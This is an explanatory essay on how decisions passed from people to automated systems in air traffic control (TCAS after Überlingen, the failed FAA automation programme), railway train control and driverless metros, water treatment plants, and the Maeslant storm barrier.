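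The controller acted too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft. They collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller and the 757 crew followed TCAS. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because the 757 would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended. The TCAS orders would also have prevented it if both crews had obeyed them.

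### Which order comes first

Before the accident, no international rule specified what a crew should do when TCAS and a controller gave opposite orders. ICAO's operating procedures described TCAS as an aid and preserved the pilots' "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. There was a note warning pilots not to manoeuvre against a TCAS advisory, but it was in an annex that mainly contained technical specifications. ICAO also told controllers not to interfere with an aircraft once its pilot had reported a TCAS manoeuvre. Controllers could follow that rule only if they received the report, and on the night of the accident the controller did not.

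The airlines' manuals differed too. The 757's operator told its pilots never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction to a TCAS order, and they had practised responding in a simulator. The Tupolev's manual described keeping a lookout and obeying controllers as the most important ways to avoid a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument, though it also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a course on TCAS but had no suitable simulator to practise in. BFU thought they would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

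The investigators concluded that the immediate causes were the controller's failure to notice the conflict in time and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS order. They also blamed the incomplete and partly contradictory rules, and the managers who had allowed one controller to work alone at night. The controller's employer, Skyguide, accepted the criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

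Regulators had already had a warning in January 2001, when a Japan Airlines crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS instruction to climb, and narrowly missed another of the company's aircraft. A violent last-second manoeuvre injured about 100 people.

The BFU recommended in October 2002 that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller told them, and ICAO amended its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a TCAS order immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the order.

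The argument for following TCAS over the controller is that TCAS coordinates the orders it gives the two crews, while a controller who doesn't know about those orders can easily contradict them. TCAS also gives orders only after normal separation has failed, when there is too little time to discuss alternatives. Neither reason depends on computers having better judgment than controllers. The weakness is that both crews have to follow TCAS. In June 2011 a Germanwings Airbus and another aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other near Bern. One crew had begun to follow TCAS and then switched to the controller's instructions, according to an Aviation Herald summary of the Swiss findings that Squawk7777 (2013) copied to a pilots' forum.

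ICAO's rule took away most of the pilot's choice about whether to follow TCAS instructions, but TCAS was still only an advisory system because a pilot had to carry them out. In 2009, Airbus automated that step on the A380 with an autopilot mode that can fly the manoeuvre, although the crew can disconnect it.

Engineers also changed the software. The version on both aircraft at Überlingen could reverse its instructions if a crew did the opposite of what they said, but only if the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart vertically. The Tupolev and the 757 were descending at almost the same height, so the software never reversed its instructions. *TCAS II version 7.1* describes this as a known fault of the earlier version and reports that European airspace now requires the corrected one. The new standard's other main change, which the FAA published, was to the wording of an instruction. Some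 pilots who heard "adjust vertical speed, adjust" had climbed or descended faster when they should have slowed their climb or descent, so the new version tells them to "level off".

Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand, but a computer works out the rules of its successor, ACAS X. Engineers assign a very high penalty to a collision and much smaller penalties to alerts and reversals. A computer on the ground then works backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the action with the lowest expected penalty for each combination of distance, height and speed. If the penalty were 10,000 for a collision and 1 for an alert, an alert would be worthwhile when it lowered the chance of a collision by more than one in 10,000. The aircraft carries the finished table and looks up the action, so the system does not learn or change in flight. The American standard for airliners appeared in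 2018, but most airliners still have TCAS.

### A plan to automate the controller

TCAS did not change controllers' daily work, but the Advanced Automation System (AAS) was meant to change nearly all of it by replacing the computers and workstations in control towers, in the facilities that handle traffic around airports, and in the centres that control aircraft en route. *FAA's Advanced Automation System* (1986), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists the FAA's goals as merging facilities, getting more work out of each controller, saving fuel and automating many of the controllers' functions.

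The Automated En Route Air Traffic Control (AERA) software was to provide most of the automation. GAO explained in 1988 that AERA would automate some controller functions and let more aircraft fly the fuel-efficient routes their operators preferred. The two aims were linked because direct routes make potential conflicts harder for a controller to track. When traffic keeps to fixed airways, a controller can concentrate on the few points where they cross, but if every flight takes its own direct route, any two might conflict. A sector with 30 aircraft has 435 pairs to check, by the same formula used for telephone connections, and a computer can compare them all continuously.

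The FAA planned AERA in three stages. The first would predict conflicts and the second would suggest solutions, so both would advise controllers. Only the third would have handed over control, with the computer choosing instructions and sending them to aircraft without waiting for a controller. Controllers would then manage the traffic as a whole and deal with exceptions.

The FAA's Advanced Automation System (AAS) never came close to automating controllers' work. Mead's *Air Traffic Control* (1993) told Congress that the FAA had estimated the system's cost at $2.5 billion in 1983, and that the estimate had risen to $4.8 billion by the time the agency signed the contract with IBM in 1988. Only eight months into the first major phase, the new workstations, the FAA and its contractor reported a delay of at least ten months (GAO, *Air Traffic Control*, 1990). By March 1991 the FAA had modified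 the contract 63 times, adding about $242 million (GAO, *Air Traffic Control*, 1991). GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (1992) reported that completion, originally due in 1996, had slipped by six years, leaving controllers with 20-year-old equipment. The FAA also had to pay for interim projects to keep the old system running during the delays (GAO, *Air Traffic Control*, 1993).

Li's *Implications of Problems and Recent Changes* puts the estimated cost at $5.9 billion by April 1994. The FAA's head announced the restructuring that June. GAO's *Advanced Automation System* records that the FAA scaled back the workstation project and renamed it the Display System Replacement. The FAA also cancelled the central computer complex that was to run the more advanced automation. By then it had spent about $2.6 billion, of which about $1.5 billion produced nothing it could use.

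The GAO summary of Mead's testimony attributes the failure to an overambitious plan agreed to by the FAA and IBM, their serious underestimation of the technical difficulty, and the FAA's weak supervision of IBM. The plan's ambitious requirements included a limit of about three seconds a year on the time the most critical functions could be unavailable. The 63 changes to the contract suggest that the FAA was still deciding what it wanted while IBM was building the system.

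These are explanations for why a large software project failed. They provide little evidence about whether a computer could have separated aircraft safely, because AERA's final stage never reached a trial with real traffic. The record of handovers therefore includes a plan for that stage but no date of first regular service.

TCAS was much easier to introduce than AAS. An airline could fit it to one aircraft at a time, and controllers carried on as before. If it broke, the rules in force in 2002 let the aircraft fly without it for up to ten days. AAS had to replace equipment that controllers were using around the clock, and the new workstations, software and procedures had to work together before controllers could stop using the old ones. TCAS also rarely has to act, and then deals with one immediate danger, usually between two aircraft. A controller plans many flights at once, and has to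 allow for weather, traffic in the next sector and pilots who can't comply.

### What the computers decide in 2026

The FAA later introduced part of AERA's first stage as a separate tool, which predicted conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead and let a controller test a change of route before giving it to the pilot. All the FAA's en-route centres had the tool by 2006. The agency replaced its main en-route computers in 2015, nearly two decades after AAS was supposed to be complete.

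Controllers' computers now match radar signals to flight plans, predict where aircraft will be, warn of conflicts and calculate good arrival times. In ordinary operations, a controller still decides which aircraft turns, climbs or slows down. Computers have more authority over departure times. In Europe, human managers decide when an airport or a block of airspace needs a traffic limit, and a central computer then assigns take-off times to the affected flights. Delaying an aircraft at the gate is safer to automate than turning one in flight, since a bad choice usually causes only a delay.

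Some planning work also remains manual. Airspace is divided into sectors, each run by a controller or team, and supervisors split busy sectors or merge quiet ones as traffic changes. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, found that supervisors alone make this decision, using information scattered over several platforms, with no integrated system to advise them. The European research programme for air traffic expects mixed teams of people and AI to do such work eventually. The system that Mussi and colleagues describe would predict when to split or merge sectors, and could either recommend the change or make it automatically. Automatic changes would hand over the division of controllers' workload, but not control of the aircraft.

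In the United States, another collision prompted the current rebuilding programme. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. TCAS had alerted the airliner's crew to traffic about 20 seconds earlier, but it did not instruct them to climb or descend. The aircraft were at about 300 feet, and TCAS gives no such instructions below roughly 1,000 feet, where a sudden manoeuvre could be dangerous. Three months later, controllers handling traffic for Newark briefly lost both radar and radio.

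The Department of Transportation published its plan in May 2025 and aims to finish the work by the end of 2028. The plan covers new radars, thousands of radios, modern data links at more than 4,600 sites, and six new control centres. Congress provided a first $12.5 billion that July, and in December the government chose the contractor Peraton to manage the work. The plan also includes a common software platform to replace the separate systems for en-route and airport traffic, which was one of the aims of AAS. Under the plan as published, controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft.

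## Railways: automatic braking and trains without drivers

Unlike TCAS, which leaves the manoeuvre to the pilot, automatic train braking applies the brakes itself. A train can't swerve, so in an emergency its driver only has to decide when to slow down. By 1914, one American railroad had a machine that could make that decision. Yet railroads did not finish installing modern automatic braking on the country's main passenger and chemical-carrying lines until December 2020. Automating the driving between stations is a separate decision. Some city metros have computers drive trains with no staff on board, the first since 1981, but almost every main-line train still has a driver.

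### The orders of 1922 and 1947

Railways divide signalled track into blocks and normally allow only one train in each block at a time. A signal at the entrance shows whether the block is clear, which protects trains as long as drivers obey it. Between 1911 and early 1922, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which then regulated American railroads, investigated 80 collisions in which drivers had failed to obey automatic signals. The collisions killed 416 people, according to *I. C. C. Modifies Train Control Order* (1924), a trade journal's abstract of the commission's findings.

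An automatic train stop connects the signal to the brakes. In one early type, a ramp beside the track touched a shoe on each passing locomotive, and the brakes came on if the signal was set to stop. Other types worked by magnetic induction, without contact. The Chicago & Eastern Illinois Railroad began using an automatic train stop on a full operating division in 1914.

Congress told the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to study automatic braking devices in 1906 and gave it power to require them in 1920. In June 1922 the commission ordered 49 railroads to install the devices on parts of their networks. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* puts the total covered by that order at about 5,000 miles. In January 1924 a second order required 47 of these railroads to equip another division and 45 more railroads to equip their first.

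The railroads replied that the devices were experimental and expensive, and that many lines didn't need them. They had some evidence for the first point. On a 54-mile branch of the Pennsylvania Railroad, the equipment failed 368 times in nine months, not counting a very few cases in which it wrongly showed a clear track. The railroad's own signal engineer thought most of the faults were curable. The ICC believed that progress would have been faster if the companies had installed more equipment, but in July 1924 it suspended the second order for 42 of the 45 newly named railroads. It had already excused the other three.

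It also let railroads use equipment that allowed an alert driver to prevent automatic braking by acknowledging the signal, and so keep control of the train. Companies and employees' representatives had both argued that an automatic stop could be unsafe for a long freight train. This arrangement is level 6 on the ten-level scale of automation, where the machine acts unless a person vetoes it. The equipment protected passengers if the driver fell asleep, but not from mistakes he made while awake.

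By 1947 automatic stops or controls covered 14,121 miles, about 6% of the track that the large railroads used for passenger trains. That June the ICC ordered railroads to install automatic stops, automatic controls or cab signals wherever any train ran at 80 miles an hour or more. Cab signals repeat the trackside signal in front of the driver but leave the braking to him. Railway Signaling's *Signaling Order Issued by ICC* reported that 27,156 miles of track still had to be equipped, with the last deadline at the end of 1952. A railroad could avoid the 80-mile-an-hour requirement by slowing its trains. The same order required block signals at lower speeds, and Railway Signaling's *Territories Involved in the I.C.C. Signaling Order* (1947) predicted that some companies would slow a train or two to avoid paying for them.

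As passengers switched from rail to road after the Second World War, the ICC and the industry let many of the automatic systems go out of use, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010). The equipment was expensive to maintain, and the railroads were struggling to survive. On those lines, drivers again had sole responsibility for braking at red signals.

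### From Darien to Chatsworth

On the evening of 20 August 1969, two Penn Central commuter trains collided head-on near Darien, Connecticut, because one had not stopped to let the other pass. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Testimony on Amtrak* gives the toll as four dead and 43 injured. The board investigates American transport accidents and can recommend rules but can't make them. In October 1970 it adopted its report on the collision and asked the Federal Railroad Administration, which could make rules, to study whether to require automatic train control where passenger trains have to meet other trains. The Interstate Commerce Commission's *Accident near Jamaica, N. Y* (1950) had already recommended a train-control system after a driver on Long Island failed to obey a signal.

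The timing was bad because much of the industry was close to bankruptcy. By the mid-1980s, microprocessors and digital radio offered an alternative to the old relay equipment. Freight railroads tested new systems with fair success but judged them too expensive to install widely. In 1990 the NTSB put automatic train separation on its first list of most wanted safety improvements. The Federal Railroad Administration paid for trials and wrote rules to encourage voluntary adoption, but in reports of 1994, 1999 and 2004 it found that the safety benefits were too small to justify requiring the technology.

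Grady Cothen, then a senior federal rail safety official, recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. finally has a system to prevent deadly rail accidents* that he and his colleagues had expected railroads to adopt automatic braking only after a very serious accident in a big metropolitan area. In 2005 a freight train ran through a switch left in the wrong position and hit a parked train, releasing chlorine gas that killed nine people. The House of Representatives later passed a bill requiring automatic braking, but industry opposition held it up in the Senate.

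On 12 September 2008 the driver of a Metrolink commuter train was texting as he approached a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles. He passed the signal and hit a Union Pacific freight train head-on. The crash killed 25 people and injured 102, according to the Belfer Center. The president signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act 34 days later, setting a deadline of 31 December 2015 for automatic braking. Mike Rush of the Association of American Railroads, the industry's lobby, told the Los Angeles Times that similar proposals had made no progress until the crash.

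The law required a system called positive train control, or PTC, on main lines with regular intercity or commuter passenger trains. It also covered main lines of the largest freight railroads that carried at least five million tons a year and chemicals that are poisonous to inhale. As in 1947, a company could shrink its obligation by changing its operations, this time by moving the chemicals to another route. A proposal in Congress would have exempted lines that would no longer carry passengers or such chemicals. The Congressional Research Service reports an estimate that this would remove 10,000 of the 70,000 miles originally covered. Congress did not pass the proposal, but the regulator adopted the change in 2012. About two-fifths of the American rail system eventually got PTC.

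### How the computer decides when to brake

PTC must prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by excessive speed, trains entering work zones, and trains running through switches left in the wrong position. The government did not prescribe a design. In a typical system, a computer on the locomotive finds its position using satellites and devices beside or in the track. It looks up the speed limits ahead on a stored map and receives the state of signals and switches by radio. It uses this information to continually calculate the distance the train needs to stop or slow down. If the driver hasn't braked when the train has little more than that distance left, the computer applies the brakes.

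For a train moving at speed $v$ and slowing at a steady rate $a$, the stopping distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 26.8 metres a second, which is 60 miles an hour, a train slowing at 0.2 metres a second every second needs

$$\frac{26.8^2}{2 \times 0.2} \approx 1{,}800 \text{ metres}$$

A train that needs about 1.8 km to stop from 60 miles an hour cannot stop in time if the driver first sees an obstruction 500 metres away, however quickly he reacts. Even slowing to 30 miles an hour for a curve takes about 1.35 km, three-quarters of the full stopping distance.

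The formula also shows why the computer needs more than the train's position. On a slope that falls one metre in every hundred, gravity cancels about 0.1 of the 0.2 m/s² of braking, and the stopping distance nearly doubles to 3.5 km. If the brakes take ten seconds to grip, the train covers another 270 metres first. The computer therefore needs the track's gradient, the train's weight and a margin for things it can't measure exactly, such as how slippery the rails are. The train may stop too late if the margin is too small, but too large a margin makes the computer brake trains that were in no danger, so the line carries fewer of them.

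Positive train control is a form of automatic protection, so the driver still chooses the speed on an ordinary run. The protection such a system gives depends on which limits it enforces. In December 2013 a Metro-North train entered a 30-mile-an-hour curve in the Bronx much too fast and derailed, killing four people. That stretch already had automatic control, but Metro-North had designed the system to keep trains apart, and it did not limit a train's speed when no other train was near.

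### The railroads' case

The railroads' economic objection rested largely on the regulator's own figures. GAO's *Department of Transportation, Federal Railroad Administration* (2010) records them for the first 20 years of the rule:

| Discount rate | Costs | Benefits | Cost per dollar of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $13.2 billion | $674 million | About $20 |
| 7% | $9.5 billion | $440 million | About $22 |

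In 2009 the agency expected maintenance alone to cost $850 million a year, against $90 million a year in safety benefits. At a discount rate of 3%, a dollar next year is worth about 97 cents today, but the gap is so wide that the choice of rate makes little difference.

The NTSB and the regulator roughly agreed about how many lives PTC could save. Jennifer Homendy, an NTSB board member, said in Trains (2021) that the board had investigated 154 accidents that PTC could have prevented, in which 305 people died and 6,883 were injured. The first was Darien, and the last, according to the NTSB (2021), was a collision at Carey, Ohio, in 2019. Those deaths average about six a year over the 50 years, and the regulator had estimated that PTC could have prevented seven a year between 1987 and 1997. The government now values a life at just under $10 million, so seven lives are worth less than a tenth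 of the expected maintenance bill.

Opponents said that the money would save more lives elsewhere. In the ten years to February 2016, 95% of the 7,695 people who died on American railroads were trespassing on the tracks or were hit at road crossings, and the law did not require PTC to prevent either. Main-line collisions had also fallen without it, from 244 in 1975 to 19 in 2015, according to federal data in *Trains*. The head of the Federal Railroad Administration credited the fall to better training, stricter operations and other changes in working practice.

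Sarah Feinberg, who ran the agency from 2015, rejected the comparison with other safety spending because she didn't believe the railroads would have spent the money on safety. That judgment about the companies doesn't make PTC cheaper. A better reason to distrust the calculation is that it relied on past accidents, so it may give too little weight to a disaster that hasn't happened yet, such as a chlorine leak in the middle of a large city. But the danger would have to be very great to close a gap of twenty to one.

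Supporters could also point to business benefits. Resor, Smith and Patel, in *Positive Train Control*, reported estimated savings to railroads and shippers of $2.2 billion to $3.8 billion a year, enough to reverse the result. According to the Congressional Research Service, the railroads didn't count on these savings because most of them depended on a more ambitious system, which tracks every train continuously and lets a central computer plan its movements. Most railroads met the deadline by adding equipment to their existing signals, which brought few of the savings.

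PTC depends on radio, and suitable frequencies were hard to obtain in cities. American locomotives also regularly run on other companies' tracks, so each railroad's equipment had to work with everyone else's. A railroad that had equipped all of its own line still had to wait for other companies to equip the locomotives they ran on it, whereas an airline could benefit from TCAS straight away. BNSF, the country's largest freight railroad, had to put up about 6,000 radio towers and fit computers to 5,000 locomotives.

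### Three deadlines

| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| October 2008 | Congress sets a deadline of the end of 2015 |
| October 2015 | Congress moves it to the end of 2018, or up to two years later for railroads that have installed the hardware and obtained the radio spectrum |
| June 2018 | PTC operates on 66% of the freight route miles that need it |
| June 2019 | It operates on about 87% of all required route miles |
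| September 2020 | About 223 route miles remain |
| 29 December 2020 | It operates on all 57,536 required route miles |

The regulator needed four years to settle the detailed rules, partly because of a court case. Some railroads started without waiting, and in 2015 Metrolink, whose train had crashed at Chatsworth, became the first to install PTC fully. Other companies spent the time lobbying for a delay. When Feinberg took over the regulator in January 2015, her safety chief told her that nobody would meet the deadline and that the railroads weren't taking it seriously.

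In May 2015 an Amtrak train entered a 50-mile-an-hour curve in Philadelphia at 106 and derailed, killing eight passengers. Amtrak was within weeks of installing automatic control on that track. Sarah Feinberg, the acting head of the Federal Railroad Administration, refused to ask Congress to extend the railroads' deadline for installing it, but Congress did so anyway. GAO (2020) found that almost all the railroads later received a further two years.

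During the extension, two accidents happened on lines where PTC was being installed. In December 2017 a passenger train derailed near DuPont, Washington, on a line that had opened to passengers before its PTC was working. The normal limit there was 79 miles an hour, just under the threshold in the 1947 order, but the train had to slow to 30 for a curve and did not. Three passengers died. Two months later an Amtrak train ran into a parked freight train at Cayce, South Carolina, killing two of the Amtrak crew. The freight railroad had temporarily switched off the signals, partly to prepare them for PTC, so dispatchers were directing trains by spoken permission.

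The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced completion two days before the final deadline. The requirement covered 41 railroads: the seven largest freight companies, Amtrak, 28 commuter railroads and five smaller freight lines that host passenger trains. Federal grants and loans supplied about $3.4 billion. The work was completed 50 years after the NTSB first recommended it, and no law required it for the first 38 of those years. The Chicago & Eastern Illinois installation, a simpler form of automatic braking, came 106 years before completion.

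Railways had to install positive train control (PTC) only on the lines the law covered, and some of those were exempt. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board was still objecting to exemptions on more than 1,400 miles of freight-owned track used by Amtrak. Passenger terminals with a 20 mph speed limit could also be exempt. Most American freight trains still have two-person crews, though the Congressional Research Service noted that PTC might make it easier to run them with one person.

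### Metros that drive themselves

City metros went further because most of them run on track that nothing else uses. The industry sorts their automation into grades:

| Grade | Who does the driving | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person drives, and a machine brakes if the train breaks a limit | American main lines with PTC |
| 2 | A machine drives between stations, while a person in the cab handles the doors and departure | London's Victoria line, 1968 |
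| 3 | A machine drives, with an attendant on board who can take over | London's Docklands Light Railway, 1987 |
| 4 | The train runs without staff on board | Kobe, 1981, and Lille, 1983 |

The Victoria line opened in September 1968 with automatic driving on every passenger train, so there is no date by which half its trains had been converted. An operator in the cab closed the doors and pressed two buttons, and the train then accelerated, kept to the speed limit and stopped at the next platform by itself. Coded electrical pulses in the rails set the train's maximum speed, and the train stopped if it received no code. Fifty-eight years later, every train still has an operator.

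Grade 2 trains keep a person in the cab mainly to notice problems. An operator can see a passenger fall onto the track or a coat caught in a door, and can lead people out if the train stops in a tunnel. A railway that removes the operator needs another way to deal with each of these situations. To keep passengers from falling onto the track, Kobe's Port Island line, which opened in February 1981, and Lille's first metro line, which opened in 1983, used walls along the platform edge with doors that open only when a train is standing behind them.

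Driverless trains were much easier to introduce on a new line. Platform doors work only if every train has its doors in the same places and stops close to the mark. The designers of a new metro can order one type of train, build straight platforms, keep out road crossings and test everything for months before admitting passengers. They can also save money on stations. Without a driver to pay for each train, a city can afford to run short trains every minute or two, and short trains need only short stations. Lille could build its stations to fit such trains, while older metros had already paid for long ones.

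### Converting an old line

Paris opened line 1 of its metro in 1900 and finished making it driverless in December 2012. By then its operator, RATP, had run line 14, which was built to run without drivers, for 14 years. Workers strengthened line 1's old platforms and fitted doors along them, mostly at night so that the line could keep carrying passengers by day. The first driverless trains entered service in November 2011 and shared the track with driven ones for more than a year, so the control system had to manage both. RATP then converted line 4, which has run entirely without drivers since January 2024.

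Platform doors help, but driverless trains can run without them. Nuremberg finished converting its U2 line to driverless operation in 2010 without platform doors, using sensors that detect a person or object on the track beside the platform. Driverless trains in Vancouver have also run without the doors since 1985.

Unions had more reason to resist converting an existing line than opening a new one, where no driver has a job to lose. RATP negotiated with them for years, promised not to dismiss line 1's drivers, moved many to other lines and trained some as supervisors. Conversion also weakened the unions' bargaining power. During the long transport strike of December 2019, the driverless lines 1 and 14 kept running while most of the Paris metro was shut or ran only at busy times. Drivers' unions in London have opposed driverless trains for similar reasons.

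The delay caused by unions is hard to estimate because the old lines where they were strong were also the hardest to rebuild. London's deep tunnels are narrow and generally have no side walkway for evacuating passengers, and many of its platforms curve. Singapore is a useful comparison because strikes there are very rare. It opened a driverless line in 2003 and has built several since, but kept staff in the cabs on the lines it had opened in the 1980s. This suggests that engineering and cost can preserve drivers' jobs even without much union pressure.

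In March 2018 the International Association of Public Transport counted 1,026 km of fully automated metro, on 64 lines in 42 cities. This was about 7% of the world's metro length, 37 years after Kobe's driverless line opened. Many more driverless lines have opened since, especially in China, but the share is still far below half, so metro driving, like automatic landing, is a censored case.

An existing railway can switch to driverless trains if its owner can control what else uses the line. The mining company Rio Tinto had moved iron ore across north-western Australia by rail since the 1960s. It approved a plan for driverless trains in 2012, made the first delivery with one in July 2018, and has since run most of its ore trains this way. It owns the mines, the port and the railway between them, so it had no visiting locomotives to equip and no passengers to protect. American freight railroads,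 by contrast, share their tracks with one another and with passenger trains. They also have public road crossings, where 2,838 people died in the ten years to February 2016.

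## Water: treatment works and a storm barrier that closes itself

A water utility, like Rio Tinto with its ore railway, usually owns everything it needs to automate. But the United States has about 50,000 water systems that supply homes all year round, most of them very small, and each automated on its own schedule. The Maeslant storm surge barrier near Rotterdam is a single structure owned by the Dutch state, and its designers chose, before it was built, to let a computer decide when to close it.

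### Valves, chlorine and the night shift

The earliest automatic devices in water supply needed no electricity. An altitude valve at the foot of a tank senses the pressure of the water above it, closing when the tank is full and reopening as the level drops. In sewage pumping stations, a float starts the pump when the pit fills. Each device automated one decision in one place, and utilities used them long before they had control rooms.

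Chlorine dosing was harder to automate. In 1908 Jersey City became the first American city to chlorinate its supply continuously, and for years afterwards workers everywhere set the dose by hand and tested samples. Some of the chlorine reacts with impurities in the water, and the rest, called the residual, protects the water on its way to the tap. If the impurities use up 1.5 milligrams per litre and the target residual is 1.0, the dose has to be 2.5 milligrams per litre. At a flow of 100 litres a second, that is 250 milligrams of chlorine a second, or 21.6 kg a day.

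If the flow drops to 40 litres a second at night and nobody adjusts the feed, the dose rises to 6.25 milligrams per litre and the residual to 4.75. American rules allow a yearly average of 4. A controller that multiplies the measured flow by a fixed dose prevents this, but it never checks the result. Closed-loop control adds an instrument downstream that measures the residual, and corrects the dose:

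$$d_{new} = d_{old} + K(r^* - r)$$

Here $d$ is the dose, $r$ the measured residual, $r^*$ the target and $K$ the strength of the correction. Suppose heavy rain washes soil into the river and the impurities now use up 1.9 milligrams per litre, so the residual falls to 0.6. With $K$ at 0.5, the controller adds 0.2 to the dose, and the residual recovers to 0.8, then 0.9, then 0.95. With $K$ at 2, it adds 0.8, overshoots to 1.4, subtracts 0.8 and keeps swinging between 0.6 and 1.4 until someone intervenes. If the water takes half an hour to reach the instrument, the controller has to wait half an hour between corrections to measure the effect of each one.

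A works needed automatic dosing and alarms that could reach an operator at home before it could run without a night shift. From the 1960s, SCADA let operators monitor many sites from one control room. Utilities then began to run some works with staff on site only by day and an operator on call at night. This was less risky than it would have been on a power grid, because if a works automatically shuts down at night, the town still has several hours of water in its reservoirs.

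Ten American states around the Great Lakes and the upper Mississippi share a set of design standards with Ontario. These allow a works that treats river or lake water to run unattended if it shuts down automatically on any major alarm and staff can still operate all of it by hand. After such a shutdown, only a person may restart it.

### Fifty thousand systems

More than 80% of the 50,000 American water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, and together they supply less than a tenth of customers. Roughly 450 systems, under 1% of the total, supply nearly half, so automated control could reach half of customers long before it reaches half of systems. Official statistics don't record which decisions machines make, so neither date can be determined.

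The cost of a control system explains much of the unevenness. A $200,000 system would cost $2 a head in a city of 100,000 people and $400 a head in a village of 500. The village also has less to gain, since it may employ one part-time operator and have no night shift to cut. Small telephone exchanges converted last for a similar reason. But a village with a single well may have needed only a float switch and a dosing pump, so its water supply may have been largely automatic for decades without a computer.

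Staffing is thin. The country has around 120,000 operators of water and sewage works. Across all its water systems and some 16,000 public sewage works, there are on average fewer than two operators for each. Large cities employ far more, while many small systems share an operator who drives between them. The shortage is a reason to automate, but it also leaves too few people to maintain the instruments or take over when they fail.

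Licensing rules can also either encourage or discourage automation. In 1996 Congress made part of the states' federal water funding depend on their licensing operators, but let each state decide when an operator had to be present. Texas requires a licensed operator on duty whenever a plant that treats river or lake water is running, unless the plant has continuous monitors that can shut it down and summon someone. A utility there can avoid staffing a night shift by buying the monitors. In a state that requires an operator on every shift, the same equipment saves much less.

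### What remote control exposed

Water control systems were at first hard to access from outside. In *Architecture for Community-scale Critical Infrastructure Coordination for Security and Resilience*, Foreman (2016) writes that around 2000, operators of critical infrastructure began replacing custom-built, isolated equipment with standard products connected to their corporate networks. Remote access was particularly useful for small utilities that shared an operator.

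Taylor recounts how, in Queensland, Australia, in 2000, a disgruntled former worker got into a sewage control system and caused raw sewage to spill into parks and rivers. He had inside knowledge of the system, so the case is weak evidence of how easily a stranger could have done it.

In February 2021 the sheriff of Pinellas County, Florida, announced that an intruder had entered the computer system of the water works at Oldsmar, a city of 15,000 people. This is the best-known American case, though it may not have been an attack. According to Good Morning America, the sheriff said that somebody had raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, which controls the water's acidity, from about 100 parts per million to 11,100. An employee noticed within minutes and acted before any harm was done. Officials said that the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers and that other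 alarms would have caught the change. *Hack exposes vulnerability of cash-strapped U.S. water plants* (2021), an Associated Press story carried by PBS NewsHour, described treatment plants as typically short of money and less well defended than the power grid.

Two years later Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's city manager at the time of the reported attack, told a conference that it had never happened. Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023) quoted him calling it a "non-event", probably a mistake by the employee who had been praised for catching it. He said the FBI had reached that conclusion after four months. The inquiry included a grand jury subpoena, according to FOX 13 News' *'Hack' of Oldsmar water plant reported two years ago*. The FBI itself said, more cautiously, that it had found no evidence of a cyberattack. CyberScoop's *Did someone really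 hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* likewise concluded only that an outside hacker may not have been responsible.

Oldsmar is therefore poor evidence that hackers were close to poisoning American cities, although officials cited it that way for two years. It is better evidence of a weakness in the design of control systems, because the software accepted a target 111 times the normal one and a person had to notice the change. A fixed upper limit on the setting would have blocked the change whether an intruder or a careless employee made it.

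On 25 November 2023, hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards took over an Israeli-made controller at a booster station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The station maintains water pressure in two townships. The controller displayed an anti-Israel message, and an alarm alerted the utility, which switched the station to manual operation. As in Ukraine in 2015, staff could still run the equipment by hand, and they kept the water flowing. The hackers also reached dozens of similar controllers in the United States, some of them belonging to other water utilities.

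Six weeks earlier the federal government had given up an attempt to check such systems. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to include the cybersecurity of control systems in their regular inspections of water utilities. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, joined by two associations of water utilities. The challengers argued that the agency had imposed a new duty without following the procedure for making rules, and that small systems could not afford it. A federal appeals court suspended the requirement in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October. Inspections normally happen every three years, so most utilities would not have had one by November, and the rule would probably not have protected Aliquippa.

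A weaker provision from 2018 remained in force. According to ProPublica, it required every system serving more than 3,300 customers to assess its own risks and write an emergency plan. Most American systems are too small to be covered. Oldsmar had finished its assessment about three months before the incident but had not yet added the recommendations to its plan.

### Why a computer closes the Maeslant barrier

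The North Sea flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. The government's advisers set a standard that defences in the densely populated west of the country should withstand a water level expected once in 10,000 years. They first planned to raise the dikes around Rotterdam. The state later chose a movable barrier across the New Waterway, the shipping channel that connects the port to the sea, and built it between 1989 and 1997. It has two hollow floating gates, each 210 metres long and 22 metres high, which rest in docks on either bank.

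Unlike a dike, a storm barrier must be closed in time to protect anyone. The design therefore had to keep the chance of a failed closure below one in 1,000. *Lessons from the Application of Formal Methods* (Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans, 1999), written partly by the software's developers, puts the human failure rate on complex tasks of this kind at about one in 1,000. At that rate, human error alone would have used up the whole allowance, leaving none for equipment failure. According to *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance* (Mooyaart, 2025), a doctoral thesis funded by Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch water authority, this requirement led the contractor to automate the whole closing procedure.

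The human error rate is open to some doubt. CGI, the company that now includes the developer, calls it scientifically proven, but error rates depend on the task, the training and the time available. A figure for one person making one decision also doesn't describe a storm surge well, since hours of warning give several people time to check one another.

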